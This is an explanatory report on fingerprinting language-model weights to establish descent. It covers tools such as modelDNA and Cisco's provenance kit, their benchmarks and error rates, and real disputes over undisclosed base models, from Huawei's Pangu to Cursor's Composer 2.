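Bin Adil and Aamir refresh their public dataset weekly, and Cisco's users can download updated fingerprints with a single command. Cisco's software checks the downloaded archive against a known hash by default. A search can find no match just because the database doesn't yet include the right family, so regular updates matter.

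An operator should keep the fingerprints of unmatched models and search again whenever a new base model is added. If Orion had appeared before anyone indexed Heron, the repeat search would find the link without downloading Orion again. Researchers who publish results need a copy of the database that doesn't change. Chang and colleagues used fixed, dated snapshots of both catalogues, so later additions could not alter their results.

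## From a similarity score to a finding of descent

The record for Orion lists a weight cosine of 0.998 with Heron's chat version and a typical cosine of 0.003 for unrelated models of that shape. The first number is convincing mainly because the second is so much lower. An investigator needs both numbers, and a rule for how far apart they must be to conclude that Orion descends from Heron.

### Comparing a score with its background

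The same score can mean very different things on different measures. A cosine of 0.92 between two models' weight matrices is nearly conclusive, while 0.92 between their normalisation gains may be no more than two unrelated models would produce. What matters is how much more often related pairs reach a given score than unrelated pairs do:

likelihood ratio = P(score | related) / P(score | unrelated)

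If 60 in 100 related pairs of models score in a certain range, but only 2 in 100 unrelated pairs do, a score in that range multiplies the odds of descent by 30. Calculating this factor requires measuring unrelated pairs as well as related ones.

Bin Adil and Aamir print this background next to every score their tool reports. They learned to do this from a dispute over a Huawei model, in which people argued for days about a correlation of 0.927 until someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated pairs. But correlations within the Qwen family reach 0.9, and Cisco's definition treats separately trained members of a family as unrelated, so 0.927 stands out much less if the background includes those pairs.

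Chang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to groups of models. They took NVIDIA's Nemotron models, found each one's nearest neighbours in a catalogue, and counted how many were Qwen models. The last row gives the share expected if neighbours were a random draw from the catalogue:

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of the 15 nearest, Cisco's weight signals | Qwen share of the 100 nearest, VAIL's behavioural fingerprint |
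|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

As the last row shows, the 20.9 per cent for models built on Qwen weights is 1.74 times the expected share. When the researchers shuffled the labels 100,000 times, chance almost never produced such a clear ordering of the three groups with either method. The two methods measure different things, and both agree with the documentation. They differ on the models with NVIDIA's own weights, which resemble Qwen in behaviour but not in weights. Training data written by Qwen models could explain this, but the researchers say differences between the catalogues could too. These results are group averages, so they don't identify the parent of any single model.

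### How modelDNA reaches a verdict

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reduces each comparison to four features: the average correlation of the standard-deviation curves, the average cosine of the norm and bias vectors, the average cosine of the sampled weights, and the average correlation of the singular values. It then combines them into a probability with a logistic model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + b₃f₃ + b₄f₄

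The f's are the features and the b's are constants fitted to pairs with known answers. A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a z of 2.2 gives 0.9. The designers don't allow b₁ to b₄ to be negative, because higher similarity should never count against descent. A negative constant would also let someone lower the probability of descent by making two models look more alike.

If the probabilities are calibrated, about nine in ten of the pairs that receive 0.9 should be related. On the artificial models that Bin Adil and Aamir generated for testing, the largest gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.045. They also fitted the constants to artificial models, and they advise users to trust the ranking of real models more than the exact probabilities.

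Sometimes a signal can't be computed for a pair of models, for instance because their matrices have different shapes. modelDNA substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, while Cisco's Model Provenance Kit leaves the signal out and increases the weight of the others. The choice can decide the result. Suppose a tool averages four signals equally, unrelated pairs average 0.3 on each, and a pair has only one available signal, with a value of 0.95. Leaving out the missing signals gives a score of 0.95, while substituting the averages gives (0.95 + 3 × 0.3)/4, or about 0.46.

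Under Bin Adil and Aamir's rule, a missing signal is mild evidence against descent, because it pulls the result towards the average for unrelated models, although they say the rule ensures that a missing signal is never evidence in either direction. This bias seems sensible for a tool whose designers consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent, but it will cause the tool to miss some real parents.

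The tool reports a positive match at a probability of 0.90 or more. Each scan ends in one of eight verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | A positive match with the same weights |
| Quantized copy | A positive match that appears to differ only by rounding |
| Fine-tune | A positive match with small changes |
| Same lineage | A positive match with heavier changes, such as long further training |
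| Likely merge | Positive matches in two different families |
| Same family, unresolved | The evidence is suggestive, with a probability between 0.50 and 0.90 |
| No match | No indexed model is a good enough candidate |
| Insufficient | There is too little usable evidence to judge |

The last three verdicts let the tool avoid naming a parent. It also reports a tie when two members of one family both match and their probabilities differ by at most 0.03. Orion would probably produce a tie between Heron's chat and base versions, and an investigator would need the weight delta to break it.

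Even when the verdict is positive, the tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" the candidate. It flags an inconsistency if the publisher names a parent and the weights strongly contradict that claim, but not if the publisher leaves the parent field blank.

### What LineageBench can show

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on LineageBench, a set of 15 models from the Hub. They took the correct answers from the organisations' technical reports, release notes and model cards rather than from the base_model field, which the tool is meant to check. They didn't score two models, the deepened SOLAR-10.7B and a copy in a 4-bit format that the tool can't unpack, because they expected the tool to abstain on both.

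The other 13 models are the positives, and they include community fine-tunes, official chat versions, models with long further training and a descendant of a merge. The tool compared each one with eight possible parents. As negatives, the researchers used 107 pairs of models from different families. Each pair was either one of the 13 models and a wrong parent, or two of the possible parents.

The tool ranked the correct parent first for all 13 models. True pairs scored at least 0.943, the score for Google's gemma-2b-it and its base, while unrelated pairs scored at most 0.660. The tool got the type of modification wrong for two models. It labelled the fine-tune Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b as a quantized copy, and it labelled AlphaMonarch-7B as "same family, unresolved" instead of "likely merge". AlphaMonarch-7B descends from a merge, and its ancestors all belong to one family.

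A method can produce no false matches in a test and still have a substantial error rate. If its false-match rate is q and the pairs are independent, the chance of no false match in 107 pairs is (1 − q)¹⁰⁷. This chance falls to 5 per cent when q is about 2.8 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the test rules out only rates above that. Similarly, finding the parent in all 13 cases rules out only miss rates above about 21 per cent.

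The 107 pairs aren't really independent, since they all come from the same 21 models. Bin Adil and Aamir also say they set their thresholds to produce no false positives on their benchmarks, so the absence of false positives is partly by design. The wide gap between 0.660 and 0.943 makes this less worrying, because any threshold within it would have worked equally well.

They describe the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty on this data, but their own highest unrelated pair lies inside it. If the wrong parent in that pair were the best candidate in a scan, the tool would presumably report "same family, unresolved" for two models from different families. This is most likely to happen when the true parent is missing from the database. A careless reader could easily mistake the result for a positive match.

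SOLAR has the opposite problem. The tool returned "no match", although one of the candidates is a parent of SOLAR. "Insufficient" would have been a better verdict, because the tool had no way to make the comparison.

LineageBench also leaves out pairs that match a model with the wrong parent from the right family, such as a model made from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B paired with version 0.3. Counting those pairs as unrelated would have been unfair to the tool, but without them the false-match figures don't measure how often it confuses close relatives. Bin Adil and Aamir had planned 300 pairs and call enlarging the benchmark their highest priority.

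### Cisco's 111 pairs

Cisco tested its Kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. It chose difficult cases, including heavy distillation, changes of number format, merged LoRAs, vocabulary extensions and unrelated models with the same tokenizer. The Kit recognised all the ordinary fine-tunes and quantized copies, and all the derivatives that another organisation had released under a new name.

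It got four pairs wrong. Help Net Security gives the precision as 98.1 per cent and the recall as 94.6 per cent, which imply three missed relatives and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes of architecture, citing the shrunken 12-layer model and the model with a rebuilt vocabulary mentioned earlier. That explains a missed relative but not the false match, since neither model in that pair was derived from the other. One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8 per cent, and at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as about 8 per cent.

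The result is also somewhat optimistic because, according to Cisco's documentation, the company set each signal's weight by its Cohen's d on the same 111 pairs used in the test. Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores of related and unrelated pairs, divided by the typical spread within each group. A signal that happened to separate these pairs well got more weight in the test. A fair test would use pairs that played no part in setting the weights.

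The Kit's verdicts for users also use different thresholds from the benchmark. It reports a "High-Confidence Match" above 0.75, a "Weak Match" above 0.65, and "Not Matched" otherwise. A pair scoring 0.72 therefore counts as a full success in the benchmark, but users see it as a "Weak Match". By default, a scan lists candidates scoring 0.50 or higher, so it can return models that the Kit labels "Not Matched". Chang and colleagues warn that the scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so 0.75 doesn't mean a 75 per cent chance of descent.

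### Screening thousands of models

A tiny error rate per comparison can become a serious problem in a large search. Suppose an operator scans 10,000 models that name no parent, and 500 of them descend from one of the 37 references in the database. The tool detects 95 per cent of these descendants and wrongly matches an unrelated model and reference once in every 1,000 comparisons.

Each innocent model goes through 37 comparisons, so the chance of at least one false match is

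1 − 0.999³⁷ = 0.036

if the comparisons are independent. The scan then gives:

| | Hidden parent | No parent in the database | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 475 | 345 | 820 |
| No match | 25 | 9,155 | 9,180 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

About 42 per cent of the tool's matches are false, even though it is right in 99.9 per cent of comparisons between unrelated models. This is because unrelated models outnumber related ones by 19 to 1, and each unrelated model goes through 37 comparisons, any of which could produce a false match.

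A bigger database makes this worse. With 184 references, the number in the catalogue that Chang and colleagues used, the same error rate would give almost 1,600 false matches, or 77 per cent of all matches.

The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and modelDNA may well do better. But at a false-match rate of 2.8 per cent, which LineageBench's results can't rule out, a scan against 37 references would wrongly match 65 per cent of unrelated models. To keep false matches to 5 per cent of all matches in this example, the tool could make only about one false match in 14,000 comparisons. Showing that the rate is this low would take around 42,000 independent pairs of unrelated models with no false matches, and the 37 references form only 666 pairs.

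Calibrated probabilities don't remove the difficulty, because they depend on how common related pairs were in the data used for fitting. If half of those pairs were related, a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, starting from even odds of descent. In the example, only one comparison in 740 involves a true parent, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 739, or a probability of about 1.2 per cent.

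An operator can handle this by checking each initial match with a second method. If the second method confirms 95 per cent of the true matches and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 451 true and 3 false matches remain. This works only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Two behavioural fingerprints might both respond to shared training data, so a behavioural match is better checked against the weights.

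A match is also far more likely to be correct when an investigator already has a specific suspicion. If outside evidence gives a 50% chance that Orion comes from Heron, and the investigator compares only those two models, about one in 950 of the same tool's matches would be false. An operator should therefore record whether a match came from testing a specific suspicion or from searching the whole database.

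### Independent comparisons of methods

Developers usually choose the models on which they test their own methods. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeafBench to compare methods on equal terms. LeafBench has 149 model instances from seven base models. Some instances are different models, and others are the same weights run with a different system prompt, sampling setting or source of retrieved documents. Pairing each instance with 13 possible source models gives 1,937 test cases.

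The researchers ran eight methods. The last column of the table shows how many true derivatives each one caught when they set its threshold to match 1 per cent of unrelated pairs:

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Caught at 1% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation curves | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues' products | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
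| Gradient | The weight changes that training on given inputs would cause | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Replies to prompts built to draw a chosen answer from the source | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MET | Whether two sets of answers have the same distribution | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Answers to a fixed set of questions | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | Numerical summaries of the meaning of answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |

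AUC, the chance that a true derivative scores higher than an unrelated model, can hide practical differences between methods. The two weight methods have almost the same AUC, but at the stricter setting, which allows a 1 per cent false-match rate per comparison, one misses 0.8 per cent of derivatives and the other 5.7 per cent. TRAP has a higher AUC than MET but catches fewer derivatives. Even the stricter setting is too loose for a search, since comparing each model against 37 references would wrongly match 31 per cent of unrelated models.

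Both weight methods had an AUC of 1.000 for every source model except the chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. The likely reason is a merge that contains only a very small share of TinyLlama. *SELF* reports that its own method, REEF, and Zeng and colleagues' products all missed this merge in a test on 65 LeafBench models. Whether a fingerprint should detect such a small contribution is debatable, although Cisco's definition counts it as descent.

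The second comparison also shows how much results can vary between tests. At a false-match rate of 1 per cent, REEF caught 62.7 per cent, close to what Shao and colleagues found, but Zeng and colleagues' products caught only 88.8 per cent. *SELF*'s method caught 97.9 per cent. Because its designers ran the test, the figures for the two rival methods are probably more informative.

The text-only methods did worst when the source was a base model that hadn't yet had chat training. MET's AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.66 for those sources and from 0.69 to 0.83 for chat versions. Shao and colleagues think chat models give a clearer signal because they answer more predictably. They consider the text-only methods they tested too unreliable for practical audits. Later methods may do better, but this kind of evidence will be least reliable for a database that mostly stores base models.

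Newer papers use the stricter measure. *Stemma* (2026) compares text-only methods on 14 source models and reports performance at 1 per cent false matches because a false claim can do legal and reputational damage. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies largely the same set-up as LeafBench to models that also handle images, and uses the same measure. A limited search found no outside test of modelDNA or Cisco's Kit, so the evidence for the two public databases still comes from the people who built them.

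### How much evidence is enough?

Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution includes an evidence standard as well as a definition. It accepts three kinds of evidence that one model descends from another:

- official documentation from the releasing organisation that names the parent and the method;
- verification of the checkpoints, by matching hashes, comparing the models layer by layer or rerunning the scripts that made the derivative;
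- an authoritative analysis by a third party that is peer-reviewed or widely cited.

A similar architecture or name isn't enough to show that one model descends from another. Chang and colleagues add that statistically similar weights aren't enough on their own either. If the evidence is ambiguous, the Constitution labels the two models as independent. Cisco reasons that a false match immediately leads to an accusation or a security alert, while manual reviews, licence audits and forensic analysis can still catch a missed match.

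The Kit doesn't follow this standard, since it can report a "Confirmed Match" based on the configuration file alone. Users should read its verdicts as the output of a detection tool, not as findings under Cisco's own rules.

One objection is that the standard makes undisclosed copying almost impossible to prove. Orion's publisher hasn't named a parent model. The file hashes differ because the LoRA changed the weights, and only the publisher has the training scripts. The only evidence left is an analysis of the weights, which seems to be the kind of similarity that the standard doesn't count.

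The objection is weaker than it looks, because the standard accepts a layer-by-layer comparison. In describing the standard, Cisco doesn't specify how close the layers must be or how this comparison differs from statistical similarity. A reasonable reading is that the comparison must show a pattern that only copying would plausibly produce. Orion would pass, because its weights are almost identical to those of Heron's chat version and the difference between them has a rank of about 16, which separate training runs wouldn't produce.

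The investigator would still have to rule out that Orion and Heron both come from a third model, or that Heron comes from Orion. The low-rank delta fits one LoRA step between the two, but it would look the same in either direction. Dated releases or a comparison with other members of the family could settle which came first. So an investigator can prove undisclosed copying when the copy is close, but needs more evidence than a high similarity score.

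The objection is a serious one for heavily altered models. After enough further training, a descendant's scores can approach those of unrelated models, and the default then labels it independent. Distillation is even harder to trace, because when a student model inherits no weights, its origin may be provable only from the developer's records or an outside analysis. Deliberate concealment can also defeat published fingerprints, so the absence of a match doesn't prove that a model is original.

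The third kind of evidence could help in these cases, but "widely cited" is a poor test of quality because people cite sensational accusations whether or not they are correct. Peer review is better but can take months, and a security team may have to decide within a day whether to keep using a model. Requiring a published analysis that anyone can rerun on identified files would be a stronger test than counting citations.

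Cisco's default also suits some users better than others. Suppose acting on a false match costs F and failing to act on a true one costs M. Acting is the better choice when the probability of descent is above

F / (F + M)

A licensor who considers a wrongful accusation 19 times as harmful as a missed copy should wait for a 0.95 probability of descent before making an accusation. A security team that considers overlooking an inherited flaw nine times as bad as running an unnecessary test should test any model whose probability of descent is above 0.10. Labelling every unclear pair "independent" would lead that team to skip tests it should run. An "unresolved" label, with the score and its background attached, would serve both the licensor and the team better.

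## Disputes in which model weights served as evidence

Accusations of model copying have usually become public before anyone agreed how much evidence was needed to prove it. The best-known case concerns Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. US export restrictions limit Chinese firms' access to Nvidia's best chips, so a strong model trained entirely on Ascend would also help Huawei promote its hardware.

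On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub. In it, Yoon and colleagues introduced their standard-deviation curves and claimed that Huawei had made Pangu by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

Yoon and colleagues' main evidence was the correlation between the curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. It was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs. The average was 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for typical unrelated pairs. The two models' feed-forward curves also looked alike, whereas those of Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, differed clearly. Pangu has a different tokenizer from Qwen, and Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had given random embeddings to the tokens that didn't match.

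Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab responded on 5 July, denying that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged that some of its code followed common open-source practice, but said it had licensed and marked all such components properly. This statement about code does not address the accusation, which was about weights.

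The accusation has technical problems. The correlation of 0.927 stands out much less when compared with pairs of models within the Qwen family. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that a rival measure they call PDF, apparently the method used in the accusation, "saturates at high values" for independently trained models. If that happens often, a high correlation is weak evidence of copying.

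The argument about further training is circular. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues concluded that even this much training doesn't erase the fingerprint. That follows only if Pangu descends from Qwen, which is what they were trying to prove. Three of the four known derivatives they used to validate the method had only been fine-tuned. The fourth, an upcycled Qwen model, is a better precedent. In Tong and colleagues' test, Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion extra tokens, scored 0.948 against Llama 2. It would be rather surprising if 26 times as much training had lowered Pangu's correlation with Qwen only to 0.927.

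Yoon and colleagues also accused Huawei of possible fabrication in its technical report and wrote that core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", though a correlation between weights can't show what anyone knew.

Nobody has settled the dispute. Someone deleted the analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy in the Wayback Machine. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers. But Huawei had published the weights, and computing the curves takes only a few lines of code, so an outsider with enough memory could have checked the 0.927 figure, though deciding what it meant was harder.

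If the two models' attention matrices have matching shapes, the cosine similarity between their weights would be a better test. A value well above zero would be strong evidence for HonestAGI's claim. A value near zero would be harder to interpret, because 13 trillion tokens of training might have removed most of the resemblance. Huawei's training records could show directly whether the model started from random weights.

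### Solar Open 100B: an accused developer cleared

In January 2026, the South Korean startup Upstage answered a similar accusation by opening its records. It had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government project that required participants to train their models from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the competing startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

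Ko compared the models' normalisation layers and found a similarity of 96.8 per cent in certain sections, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. As explained earlier, even unrelated models have similar normalisation gains. If the figure is a plain cosine, gains with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18 would be enough to produce it:

1 / (1 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.969

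Choosing the most similar sections would raise the figure further. Ko's number therefore could not support an accusation without a comparison with other unrelated models.

Upstage held a public verification session in Seoul the next day and disclosed the model's entire training record. Ko had also raised suspicions about the code. According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the company had reused parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase so that more programs could run the model. Upstage corrected its licence notice to credit the source.

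Ko apologised publicly. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute was over by 6 January. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry still planned an additional check of Upstage's submission before its mid-January evaluation. The case supports the advice in *Stemma* to read similarity scores alongside development records and never use them as the sole basis for attribution.

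### Llama3-V and Reflection-70B

The Llama3-V case of June 2024 ended in an admission. A small team that included two Stanford undergraduates had released Llama3-V, a language model with image input. Other developers claimed that the team had copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had the same structure and configuration file, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences between their weights followed a bell curve centred near zero. This pattern would fit a copy with a little random noise added, but fine-tuning can also produce a bell curve, and even unrelated models differ by amounts that average about zero. The size of the differences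 is better evidence than the shape of their distribution, and their singular values could help separate noise from training.

The models' names also suggest that both teams started from Meta's Llama 3. If so, their language weights would be similar even if neither team had copied the other. However, a behavioural test showed that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts, and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. According to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, said that his team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and never published the data. Llama 3 is therefore very unlikely to be the source of the shared mistakes.

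The Llama3-V team hid its model after the accusation. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that undergraduates Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg apologised on 3 June.

The September 2024 dispute over Reflection-70B was about what kind of model it was. Its maker, Matt Shumer, advertised it as a breakthrough fine-tune, so people already knew it had a parent model. Members of the open-model community subtracted weights to check the claims, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that the comparison showed the claims "didn't hold up". Shumer apologised that month. Such a comparison can identify the parent and show how much the fine-tuning changed, but judging whether a model performs as advertised requires running it on the same tests.

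### Cursor's Composer 2 and other undeclared bases

A developer known as Fynn identified the base of Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, without using model weights. Cursor had described the model as "in-house" when it launched in March 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Fynn sent the traffic from Cursor's program through a debugging tool and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, with additional reinforcement learning.

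A company could choose a misleading identifier, but in this case Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to disclose the base a mistake. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the base, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That may be a fair measure of Cursor's own work, but Composer 2 would still descend from Kimi under Cisco's definition. When Cursor launched Composer 2.5 in May, it named Kimi K2.5 at the start of the announcement.

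Also in March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten (2026) called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Rakuten had said only that it built on work from the open-source community, but users claimed that the model was a version of DeepSeek-V3. According to Coinlive, they had found "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file, and its size and context length also matched. The configuration alone doesn't prove descent. But KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) gives the model's size as about 700 billion weights, and training that many from scratch would be very expensive. Inherited weights seem more likely, and computing the cosine similarity between the two models' weights would be a simple way to check.

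Similar suspicions about closed models rest on behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* reported that answers from Writer's palmyra-x5 matched Qwen's. Their distance from Qwen3-235B's answers was 0.141, while the median distance between two sets of answers from the same model was 0.140. The researchers describe this as a statistical finding, make no claim about Writer's intent and discuss innocent explanations. Such comparisons can mislead when a derivative has been heavily trained. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5, a documented Llama derivative, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

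### Traces of the chips that created a model

Weights can also contain evidence about hardware. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* claimed that four Chinese companies had created six recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US licence for export to China. Unemployment Labs is a nonprofit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

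Like SeedPrints, the analysis relies on traces of the initial random weights that survive training. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, software fills the matrices with numbers that look random but depend entirely on a starting number, the seed.
2. The chip divides this work among many parallel workers called threads. For a large matrix, each of the chip's processor cores uses 2,048 threads, so chips with more cores use more threads.
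3. Each thread has its own list of numbers, and the threads fill positions in turn. With three threads, a row might begin a₁ b₁ c₁ a₂ b₂ c₂. With four, the same seed gives a₁ b₁ c₁ d₁ a₂ b₂. The arrangement therefore depends on the number of threads.
4. Training changes most of the weights but leaves a faint correlation with their starting values. Some weights barely change, such as those for tokens that never appeared in the training text.
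5. The researchers try many seeds and thread counts, choose the combination that best matches the published weights, and test it on other weights that they had kept out of the search.

The thread count points to a group of chips:

| Chips | Cores | Threads | Recent models that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Ling-3.0-flash |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
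| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

A very faint correlation is enough because models have so many weights. For example, a correlation of 0.005 over 100 million independent weights is 50 standard deviations above zero. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations and expected the strongest match arising by chance to reach about 8 standard deviations. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

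In tests on 24 models whose developers had disclosed the hardware, the method's results all agreed with the disclosures. If the tests are independent, this rules out error rates above about 12 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. One of the models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, matched the 152-core layout of the GB200 chips named in its technical report.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips. The main alternative to Blackwell is AMD's MI300X, another restricted chip, which can produce the same layouts if it is set to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. AMD and Nvidia chips give slightly different results for one calculation, and the researchers found 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash where this difference should show. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none. The test was inconclusive for the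 other five models, but the researchers consider AMD very unlikely because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way.

The evidence concerns the chips that generated the initial weights, and a developer could then train the model on different hardware. Unemployment Labs says the fingerprint supports but does not prove the inference that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips, although its list of findings calls them "Blackwell-trained". Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using …* also presented the finding as evidence about training. The estimate that each run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months assumes that developers used the same hardware to generate the initial weights and train the model.

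The analysis also does not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. Chinese firms can legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The US government had already alleged that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on others abroad (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). A limited search found no response from the four companies to the November analysis and no independent replication of it.

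The recovered seeds can also help with ancestry. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, so the researchers suggest that it may be K3 with further training. Moonshot could also have started two separate runs from one seed, so anyone recording K3 as the parent should first compare the weights directly. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of the model matches B200 or B300 chips. A similar mismatch in an unknown model could show which parts its maker added later.

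### Would a standing database have helped?

In the cases above, an anonymous group, a competitor, outside developers and users, and a nonprofit did the checking. None had an official role as a neutral examiner. Bin Adil and Aamir write that in the Pangu, Reflection-70B and Llama3-V cases, someone with the right skills "happened to spend a weekend on it". After the Upstage dispute, people in the South Korean industry called for a scientific and transparent verification system, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*.

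Others could repeat the analyses of Pangu and Solar Open because the weights were available. The same was true of Llama3-V until its makers hid it. A database that had already fingerprinted Llama3-V would have preserved some of the evidence. Outsiders could check much less about Composer 2, because Cursor hadn't published its weights and soon blocked the method Fynn had used to read the identifier.

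A database would probably have made the most difference in the Upstage case. Ko could have compared the 96.8 per cent score with scores for many unrelated models and might never have made the accusation. A database could also have quickly resolved the question about Rakuten, since DeepSeek-V3's weights are public.

A fingerprint database would have exposed the copying in Llama3-V only if it held an entry for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A database consisting mainly of base models would probably have returned Llama 3, which was already clear from the name. A database of weights would not have identified the base of Composer 2, and a behavioural match might have failed after so much additional training.

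In the Pangu dispute, a fingerprint database could have provided a larger set of models for comparison and several independent signals within a day. A high cosine similarity between Pangu's weights and those of its suspected parent might have ended the dispute. If the similarity had been low, people would have argued about whether training on 13 trillion tokens could hide the traces of a parent model, and Huawei's records would still have been the best evidence.

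## Laws, licences and policies that depend on a model's ancestry

In the disputes described above, people mostly wanted to know a model's ancestry to judge its maker's honesty, but ancestry can also have legal consequences. A US agency may have to remove a product because of the model inside it, and a company that builds on Meta's Llama has to put "Llama" in its model's name. These rules depend on different facts about a model's history, and fingerprints can reveal only some of them.

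### The US order on DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have (document 2026-21447). The order dates from months earlier, but reports differ on the exact date. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives its release date as 24 July, and Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also places it in July. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates it to 26 June.

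The order doesn't apply to national security systems. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

Ancestry matters because DHS extended the ban to third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". News reports on the order include no definition of this phrase. In software, an implementation is usually working code that carries out a design, but the phrase could also mean a running copy of a DeepSeek model, a product that contains DeepSeek's weights, or anything made with a DeepSeek model's help.

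Other bans avoid the problem because they depend on facts about the company behind the product. The Governor of Virginia's 2025 ban, *EO 46*, covers the DeepSeek app and any other application "developed by DeepSeek", so the publisher's identity is usually enough to apply it. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes a defence law that names DeepSeek and covers AI systems domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under foreign influence or control. A weight fingerprint is irrelevant to these bans unless someone has relabelled a banned model.

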